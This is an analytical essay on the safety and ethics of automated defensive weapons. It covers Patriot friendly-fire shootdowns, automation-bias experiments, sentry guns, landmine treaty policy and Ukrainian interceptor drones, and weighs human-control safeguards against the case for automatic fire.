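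DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the causes, because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had labeled a missile. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

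Hawley blames both shootdowns partly on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but in the ministry's account, the Patriot crew chose to fire on the Tornado. A rule that a person must approve every shot would therefore not have saved the aircraft. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

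### The F-16 that fired back

On March 24, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the battery was preparing to fire. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing.

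It is unclear whether anyone in the battery had chosen the F-16 as a target. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the weapon. But StrategyPage, a military news site, gives no source for this claim, so its account is weak evidence.

The pilot fired in self-defense, as the Patriot crew would have if it had fired. Each side had reason to fear an attack from the other, and the pilot could not tell whether the radar was about to guide a missile at the jet. A defensive weapon can therefore provoke an attack on itself just by tracking a friendly aircraft.

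Other pilots also feared Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history by Benjamin Lambeth, which describes aircrews releasing chaff, maneuvering hard and calling radar planes to get Patriot batteries to break their locks. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

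### The F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed White on April 2 near Karbala as he was returning from a mission. By then commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by requiring batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

On April 2, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that he wanted only to prepare for a shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher became ready, Patriot fired.

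There was no ballistic missile to hit. According to Hawley, the interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker near the expected intercept point and found White's jet instead. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

The safeguard failed because people understood "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, when in automatic mode giving that order was the decision to fire. This case fits the fear of a machine firing by itself much better than the Tornado case does, because nobody at headquarters meant to authorize a shot yet. The procedure was also badly designed, since people can take a second look only if firing requires a separate command.

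An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, according to its spokeswoman, cited in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

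### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in the 30 days of the war. It put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms for each missile it correctly identifies. This is known as the base-rate problem.

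Suppose that Patriot recognizes every real missile and misidentifies a friendly flight as a missile with probability *e*. The expected share of missile alarms caused by friendly aircraft is then roughly 41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9). The error rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed error rate | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
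| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 41 | 9 | 82% |

If Patriot misclassified only one in 10,000 friendly flights, about four of every thirteen alarms would still be caused by friendly aircraft. Reducing that share to 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in 450,000.

The actual outcome falls between the first two rows. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights, but this is a poor estimate of *e* because it rests on only two events. Many flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Board thought the roughly 60 batteries in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so Patriot's errors were extremely rare per observation.

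The calculation also does not fit the F/A-18 shootdown well, because Patriot tracked a missile that did not exist rather than misidentifying the aircraft. The number of such false tracks depends on how many radars are operating and how they interfere with one another. Heavy air traffic makes each false track more dangerous, because the interceptor is more likely to encounter an aircraft.

The same error rate would be much less worrying in a war with more missiles. If an enemy had fired 500 that month, four false alarms would have been less than 1 percent of the total. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. But the American directive's exemption covers time-critical attacks as well as saturation attacks, so a single ballistic missile is enough to qualify, no matter how many friendly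 aircraft are nearby.

A defender of automatic fire can point out that missiles that get through also kill people. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, more than nine times as many people as Patriot's two mistaken shots killed in 2003. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

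The Army could have avoided the Tornado's loss without weakening its defense against ballistic missiles, because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were separate. Narrowing those criteria would have exposed radar crews to somewhat more risk from anti-radiation missiles, which Iraq was not known to have. Many commanders would reasonably accept some risk to their own pilots if the only alternative to automatic fire were no missile defense, but the Army did not face that choice.

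### Whether a supervisor is a real check

Defensive exemptions often depend on an operator who can stop the weapon. Hawley argues that this operator usually provides much less protection than people expect. He recalls that after the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could be alert for "one minute of panic" after nearly a whole day of boredom.

Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a screen closely for hours when nothing happens, and that an operator who has not been controlling the system takes longer to notice and understand a problem. Crews tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and their skills decline because they seldom use them. The operator then has to take over in the most confusing situations, which are also the hardest to practice in a simulator. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice,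 fully automated.

In 1992, Hawley drafted a paper warning the Army about the risks of automating air defense. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him it had "predicted everything" that happened. The Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 war. American law required "positive human control" over automated defenses, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it, and officials could treat the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

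The usual reply is that these are faults in one army's practice that better training, IFF and firing rules can fix. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site, takes this approach. It compares the failures behind the Tornado's loss to holes that happened to line up in slices of Swiss cheese, and looks for lessons for Australia's own air defense missiles. If several failures had to coincide, fixing any one of them might have prevented the accident.

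That reply works better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18, as a comparison of possible repairs suggests.

| Repair | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No, because the false track was of a ballistic missile |
| A working Mode 4 transponder | Yes, according to the British board | Probably not, because the computer was not tracking the aircraft |
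| Better links to headquarters | Probably | Doubtful, because the order came from headquarters |
| A separate human command for each shot | No, because the crew chose to fire | Perhaps, because the director had not meant to fire yet |
| Practice with false alarms | Perhaps | Perhaps |

No single repair would clearly have prevented both accidents. Practice with false alarms could have helped in both, but it is one of the more expensive repairs and among the easiest to cut in peacetime. Hawley agrees that crews can become much safer. He cites air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where staff manage dangerous technology reliably because they are always looking for small errors. He did not think Patriot units met that standard in 2003 or 2017.

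Ding adds that training cannot fully make up for bad design. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, since it had already spent the money. Ding blames a development process in which soldiers try out a system only near the end, when changes are expensive. His account helps explain why reported faults persist, but it is less useful for judging how much risk would remain in a well-designed system.

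Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, where an operator who interferes too much could let some through. He objects to treating the operator as a safeguard without giving that person the time, information and practice to act as one. An exemption that requires only that an operator be able to intervene has the same flaw.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

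Investigators studied only the cases that went wrong, so the shootdowns can't be used to estimate how often automation bias occurs. Experiments can measure its frequency under controlled conditions, though with much less at stake.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to view each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still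 in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Holding other factors constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

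Switching is not always a mistake, however. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so a typical participant had good reason to listen to advice. The experiment shows who is more easily swayed by a machine, but is less informative about how much they should have trusted it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong,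 the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

This supports the view that training helps but does not prove it. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, partly because they chose to apply and were admitted, and the researchers surveyed them three years later, after AI had become much more familiar. Cadets had also scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjustment for skill should account for some of that gap, but perhaps not all of it.

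The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. This is a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine more than its record justifies. But the figure is probably too high, because it seems to count as rejections the cases where cadets were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The 516 cadet trials are close to the number expected if the researchers had included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

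Cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, 8.5 percent of the time compared with 4.6 percent. In the experiment, advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat the extra switching as well-calibrated trust, but it would be that only if the description were accurate. The Army had told its Patriot crews to trust the system, and people who respond sensibly to such assurances will make more mistakes when the assurances are wrong.

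Patriot crews also had a harder task than the experiment's participants. Participants formed their own view before they received any advice, while a Patriot crew saw the computer's label from the start. Participants could look at the aircraft, but the Patriot crew saw the Tornado only as a symbol. No one in the experiment believed that a missile would kill them if they hesitated. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

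### What the military changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected pilots, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. There were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that phase of the war, but it also fired no more missiles, so its record after the restriction is little evidence that crews had become better at identifying aircraft.

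The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over major decisions, and changes to software, displays and training to support that control. It also wanted the military to fix Mode 4 IFF and share aircraft tracks more reliably between systems. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had committed enough resources to fixing it.

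Britain's changes were more specific. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircrew check their IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail. These changes would have addressed a failure that the downed Tornado's crew had no way of noticing. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

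Hawley thought the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But by 2017 training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still controlled permission for Patriot to fire.

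### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Shortly after 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which were facing attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

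Many people suspected the Patriot system, which Kuwait operates. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* called this the general consensus and treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons. It also acknowledged a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead.

The fighter is the more likely explanation, though Central Command has apparently not confirmed it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the jet may have launched several missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that missiles from a fighter would help explain why everyone survived. Fighters' missiles usually have smaller warheads than large ground-launched ones, and both Patriot hits in 2003 killed everyone aboard.

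If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the incident is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because a person chose the targets. Faulty data from a radar or IFF system could still have misled the pilot, but no public evidence establishes that. If Patriot was responsible, investigators would need to find out which mode it was in and whether its crew had approved the shots.

On December 4, 2026, a U.S. F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles toward ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Its first statement did not identify the other aircraft, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, so it is too early to tell whether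 automation played a part.

If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft over Kuwait in one morning than all the Patriot batteries did in the 2003 invasion. Requiring a person to choose each target would not have saved the F-15Es. Reliably sharing aircraft positions might have, and the Defense Science Board had asked for that in 2005.

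## Sentry guns and landmines

The Patriot crews that killed airmen in 2003 thought they were aiming at missiles, but sentry guns and antipersonnel landmines are meant to hit people. These guns and mines are otherwise about as defensive as a weapon can be, because they stay in one place and are used against intruders. If a defensive role were enough to justify letting a machine fire by itself, it would justify them too.

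### What the guns can do, and where armies have used them

A sentry gun is a gun turret with cameras and software that find and track people. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists only three models. Samsung finished developing the SGR-A1 in 2006, Israel's Rafael finished Sentry Tech in 2007, and South Korea's DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II in 2010.

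All three combine ordinary and infrared cameras and recognize people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The Super aEgis II carries a 12.7-millimeter machine gun and, by its maker's figures, can detect a person 3 kilometers away by day and 2.2 at night. It can reportedly also detect explosives under a person's clothes, and DODAAM was working on software to recognize uniforms. The SGR-A1 reportedly recognizes arms raised in surrender. Most of these claims come from the makers or the press, and neither company seems to have published error rates.

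According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas as an enemy, then challenges the person to speak an access code. American ships in the Gulf in 1988 likewise labeled every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy." But the SGR-A1 apparently cannot fire on its own. Like Sentry Tech, it only alerts an operator, who can watch the person on video, speak a warning through the gun's loudspeaker and decide whether to fire. SIPRI reports that each SGR-A1 needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

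Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 was deployed. Its maker, Samsung Techwin, reported successful deployments along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone, according to the trade site Security Informed. SIPRI says the gun was never deployed in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons there, and had been retired by 2017. Army Technology describes an armed trial at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. SIPRI and Army Technology could both be right if the post stood just outside the boundary. The South Korean army also tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan.

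### Why buyers asked for a human check

DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to do everything itself, including questioning and warning an intruder aloud before it fired. Jungsuk Park, one of the company's engineers, told the BBC that every customer had asked for safeguards because "they were concerned the gun might make a mistake" (Parkin, 2015, *Killer robots*). DODAAM then gave the gun three modes. In the first and most restrictive, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand. In the second, an operator watches and can override the gun, and in the third, nobody supervises it. The company told SIPRI's researchers that all its users had chosen the first.

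The buyers' caution is telling because the gun reportedly guards air bases and important infrastructure in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and the Pentagon's exemption for local defense covers places like an air base with people on it. These buyers asked for a lock on a gun that could fire by itself, whereas navies bought Phalanx with its automatic mode to protect crewed ships. But the gun had only a few buyers, and the evidence for their reasons comes from the company selling it.

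The lock also depends on the owner, because DODAAM can change most of the safety features at a customer's request, according to StrategyPage (2020). StrategyPage also reports that the usual "intruder" is an animal and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever fired on people in automatic mode. On a quiet border, then, most alarms are harmless, and an operator can dismiss them at a glance.

The operator usually has time to look carefully at a target. A person walking at 1.4 meters a second needs about 36 minutes to cover the 3 kilometers at which the Super aEgis II can supposedly detect someone by day. A runner at 4 meters a second needs more than 12 minutes, and a truck at 15 meters a second needs 200 seconds. Hills, trees and fog would shorten these times considerably. But if an operator takes two seconds to approve a shot, the runner advances only 8 meters in that time, while a slow anti-ship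 missile advances 600. The best argument for automatic fire at sea is that people are too slow to approve each shot, and it hardly applies to one person crossing a field.

The argument for letting sentry guns fire without an operator is stronger when a crowd attacks, because one operator may be responsible for several guns. Attackers can also stop the operator from firing.

### Israel's border guns on October 7, 2023

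Israel put guns along its border with Gaza, including Sentry Tech, to prevent a breach of the fence. Soldiers fired them from a control room. When Hamas attacked at about 6:30 a.m. on October 7, 2023, it struck the equipment that linked those soldiers to the border. According to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the gun turrets, while snipers shot at surveillance cameras. Hamas also jammed communications out of the Israeli army's southern Gaza headquarters.

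*Hamas Drones Targeted IDF* (Yaron, 2023) describes a Hamas video in which a drone places an explosive on a tower with a remote firing system, and a blast a few seconds later appears to disable it. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that such drones cost as little as $6,500 and that the border fence cost $1 billion. It is unclear from these accounts how many guns the drones disabled and how many others fired.

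The attack is a weaker argument for automatic fire than it first appears. A gun that needs no operator still works when someone cuts its link to the control room, but a bomb on the turret disables it just as it would a remotely operated gun. The Super aEgis II can raise its barrel only 60 degrees, so even a gun like that could not have aimed at a drone directly overhead.

If the link is down, nobody can stop the gun. It would no longer be an operator-supervised weapon, and the Pentagon's exemption for local defense would not cover it even if its targets were vehicles. Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. Israel's Trophy system, which protects armored vehicles by destroying incoming rockets, reportedly shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if communication fails. A border gun with that rule would have shut down on October 7, but without the rule, an enemy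 could remove human control by jamming a radio.

Hamas also took hostages back into Gaza that morning. A gun that recognizes people by heat and movement could not have told the hostages from their captors. An automatic gun might have killed some of the attackers on their way in, but it might also have killed hostages as they were being taken to Gaza.

The failure therefore supports spending on more robust links, protection against drones and soldiers near the fence more than it supports removing the operator.

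### The landmine as an autonomous weapon

A soldier lays a landmine and leaves it to explode when a single condition is met, often a certain weight on a pressure plate. No one decides at that moment whether it should fire. Armies had used mines this way for generations before people worried about AI. A mine arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, although a pressure plate "selects" targets only in a loose sense.

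Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so they do not need the senior review that an automatic sentry gun would. A regional military commander can approve the use of antipersonnel mines. The two approvals are not quite equivalent, because the review covers whether to build and field a kind of weapon, while the commander approves a particular use. Still, the gun is subject to the stricter check even though it might recognize raised hands and a mine cannot recognize anything.

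The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, is the closest existing equivalent to an international ban on autonomous weapons, and it has no exemption for defense. It prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* explains that the treaty allows command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off. Because the rule depends on who or what triggers the explosion, a government defending its territory must follow the same rule as the invader if both have joined.

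### The Korea exception

At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 on the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, the United States asked to keep using them in Korea, where they were part of the plan for slowing a North Korean invasion. It also asked for a delay before the ban took full effect and for permission to use systems that scatter antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines to protect them. The other governments refused, and the final text allows no reservations. Many of these governments, and the campaigners who had pushed for the treaty, wanted a ban without exceptions, partly because any country with a dangerous neighbor could ask for the same exemption.

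Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty on December 3 and 4, 1997. The United States did not sign. It later aimed to join by 2006 but abandoned that goal in 2004, according to Just Security.

President Obama's administration adopted the Korea exception as national policy in 2014, giving up antipersonnel mines everywhere else. It cited the American commitment to South Korea's defense and the "unique circumstances" of the peninsula, according to DoD News (2014). President Trump lifted the geographic limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. KPBS (2022) reported that the United States by then had no minefields of its own in Korea, but had promised to support South Korea's defense, which includes such mines, and still had a stockpile of 3 million. In late 2024, about two years after restoring the limit, Biden's government sent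 antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, apparently treating a second defensive war as deserving the same exception.

### Present American policy

Hegseth removed the geographic limit again on December 2, 2025, in a Department of War (2025) memo. His case for mines is mainly defensive. He says they protect units from being outflanked or overrun, steer attackers into places where other weapons can hit them, and reduce the number of soldiers needed. He ordered a new policy within 90 days and issued interim rules to apply until he signed it. It is unclear whether he has.

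The interim rules allow only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them if self-destruction fails. A regional commander may authorize them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and must tell the defense secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. Forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record where the mines are, and deal with them promptly after active hostilities end.

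The Pentagon said in 2020 that an American mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of still being active after its set period. At that rate, a field of 10,000 mines would almost certainly have none left active. Experts quoted in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* warned that such mines do fail. If one in a hundred failed, about 100 mines in the same field would remain active. Self-destruction also doesn't protect anyone who enters the field before the set period ends.

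Defensive weapons of this kind can also appear far from any American defensive line. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs showed American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines scattered across a residential area outside Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified the mines, and this seems to have been the first American use of landmines in more than two decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aircraft drop these mines using a system called Gator. Iranian state television said that several people had died, and state media reported that some of the mines exploded when people handled them. CBS News could not independently verify the images (*U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*).

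Gator can also carry antipersonnel mines, and in April Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether American forces had used any. The photographs show only anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not ban. If the reports are right, though, an air force took a weapon justified as protection for defending troops and dropped it near homes in an enemy's country.

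### Why five countries left the treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa treaty, most recently Poland on February 20, 2026. All five are on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region," according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty during the war, though the treaty does not allow this. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual report, found that Ukraine had used mines too. The treaty still binds 162 countries.

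These five governments have about as good a claim to be defending themselves as any government could. Their countries are much smaller than Russia, they have watched it invade a neighbor, and they want mines for their own territory. Mines could provide a serious military benefit by slowing an invasion while reinforcements arrive and by requiring fewer soldiers. The benefit doesn't depend on a lack of time for human decisions, because an army lays a minefield over hours or days, and a soldier with a command-detonated charge could often wait to see who was coming. The difficulty is having enough soldiers to watch a long border under artillery fire.

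Campaigners respond by pointing to the casualties. Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians, and half of those were children. At least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition, said that if the five countries use mines, clearing the land and helping victims could take decades and enormous resources.

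These figures are weaker evidence about a Finnish or Polish minefield than they first appear. The count includes cluster munition remnants and other unexploded weapons as well as mines. Of the nearly 6,300 people killed or injured in 2024, 1,540 were casualties of manufactured antipersonnel mines and 2,077 of improvised mines, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now*. Half of the 2025 total came from Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. A stable government that fences, marks and maps its minefields should do much less harm, and it would mainly be endangering its own citizens in order to protect them.

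However, Syria supports the campaigners on another point, that mines keep working after the purpose they were laid for has lapsed. Casualties there rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, because people were going home after the Assad government fell. A government can be confident about its maps and fences in peacetime, but an invasion may destroy the fences, move the front line and put the minefield under someone else's control.

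The governments that refused the American request for an exception in 1997 were right that other countries would want exceptions too, though the refusal did not stop those countries from withdrawing once they felt threatened. If the treaty had allowed mines on certain borders, Finland might have mined its frontier and remained bound everywhere else, and the United States might have joined. But such a treaty would have accepted antipersonnel mines as legitimate, with factories and stockpiles to supply them, and that would have made it harder to shame governments and armed groups into giving them up.

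### How these weapons differ from missile interception

Sentry guns and minefields stay in one place and cover a small area, two features that are supposed to make autonomous weapons safer. They differ from a ship's gun in four other features.

| | Ship's gun on automatic | Sentry gun on automatic | US self-destructing mine | Persistent mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | Missile or aircraft | Person | Person or vehicle | Person or vehicle |
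| Time active | Minutes, if the crew switches it on for one attack | As long as its owner chooses | Up to 30 days | Years or decades |
| Who else may come near | Friendly and civilian aircraft | Civilians, defectors, guards | Civilians, friendly troops | Anyone, including families returning after a war |
| If the target gives up | A missile cannot | The gun must recognize it | The mine still explodes | The mine still explodes |

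The kind of target matters a great deal, and the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive reflected this by excluding weapons that select humans as targets from its exemption. But the kind of target a weapon is designed for isn't sufficient by itself. Anti-tank mines are meant for vehicles, yet those near Shiraz reportedly killed people who picked them up.

How long a weapon stays live matters more than the table suggests. A mine that lasts 30 days is live more than 8,000 times as long as a ship's gun that its crew switches to automatic for a five-minute attack. The crew has a specific reason to expect a missile during those five minutes, while nobody laying a mine can know who will be standing there in three weeks. Hegseth's interim rules encourage the military to look for systems that operators can activate remotely when a threat is imminent and switch off afterwards. Such systems would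 make a minefield more like Phalanx, and would probably save more civilians than any rule about defensive purposes.

Controlling who can enter helps as well. SIPRI describes a dispute among lawyers over sentry guns without a human operator. Some think such guns are always unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers or weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Others would allow them where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present, and give the DMZ as an example. But North Korean soldiers have crossed the DMZ to defect, and a rule that everyone inside is an enemy is most likely to be wrong about defectors, whom South Korea would want to let through.

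Surrender is the hardest problem to solve by design. An incoming missile remains a legitimate target until it hits something or falls into the sea, but a soldier can stop being one in a second, by dropping a rifle or collapsing from a wound, and the law of war then forbids shooting them. Even a gun that identified enemy soldiers perfectly would also have to recognize what they were doing, including when someone surrenders in an unexpected way or cannot raise both arms. The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and some critics hold that such killing violates human dignity even when the machine makes no mistake.

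Human guards shoot surrendering people too, sometimes because they are afraid. A remotely operated gun can reduce that danger, because its operator is in a control room and risks only a machine by waiting. Unlike a sailor with a missile five seconds away, the operator can let an intruder come close, call out a second warning and see how the intruder responds.

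## Interceptor drones and the Golden Dome missile shield

Sentry guns and mines stay where soldiers put them, but newer defensive weapons fly out to meet the attacker. Interceptor drones chase attack drones across open ground, and the United States wants interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile over the country that launched it. The farther a weapon travels, the harder it is to tell from its position whether it is being used to defend or to attack.

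### Interceptor drones and turrets in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that carry a warhead and cruise at about 50 meters a second. On one night in September 2025 it launched about 800 drones. Ukraine cannot afford a large air defense missile for each of them, so in 2025 and 2026 it turned increasingly to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. One of the best known is the Sting, a bullet-shaped quadcopter that can reportedly fly at more than 80 meters a second. A typical interception goes roughly like this:

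1. Radar or acoustic sensors detect a Shahed, and a crew nearby receives its position, height and course.
2. The crew launches an interceptor, and a pilot steers it toward the Shahed over a video link.
3. The pilot finds the Shahed in the camera picture. If the interceptor has automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target.
4. The software follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

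The software takes over in the final approach, where human pilots are weakest. An interceptor flying at 80 meters a second gains only 30 meters a second on a Shahed it is chasing, so it closes the last 500 meters in 17 seconds, compared with less than four in a head-on approach. A person has already selected the target by then, so the drone is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Several companies are working on interceptors that also find the target on their own.

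A Shahed detected 20 kilometers away takes 400 seconds to arrive, so lack of time is a poor argument for letting interceptors choose their own targets. A shortage of pilots is a better argument. Suppose 50 Shaheds cross one unit's area within ten minutes. If each interception occupied a pilot for all of that time, the unit would need 50 pilots. If the interceptors flew themselves and one person approved each target in five seconds, that person could approve 120 in the same ten minutes. Automating the flight therefore saves most of the labor, and a person can still choose the targets.

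Ukraine also has automatic turrets such as the Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a motorized mount that reportedly finds, tracks and aims at drones with little human help. It stays in one place and has a short range, but its stray rounds can hit whatever lies behind the target, as can those from the land-based guns that protect bases from rockets.

Mistakes by these weapons are probably less deadly than Patriot's were, mainly because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. Most other small drones in the air are military, and hitting a friendly one wastes money but kills no one. But Ukraine also hunts drones with helicopters and propeller-driven training planes, which fly at similar speeds and get close to their targets. Software that attacked anything slow with a propeller could easily attack one of them. Many more such aircraft would be at risk if a country used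 the same software around a working airport.

### What turns an interceptor into an attack drone

An interceptor whose pilot marks the target may need no new software to attack a truck, because its terminal guidance follows whatever object the pilot has marked. Russian and Ukrainian crews already use similar guidance on drones that attack vehicles. The small explosive charge that destroys a Shahed would not get through a tank's armor, but it could wreck a car or kill people nearby.

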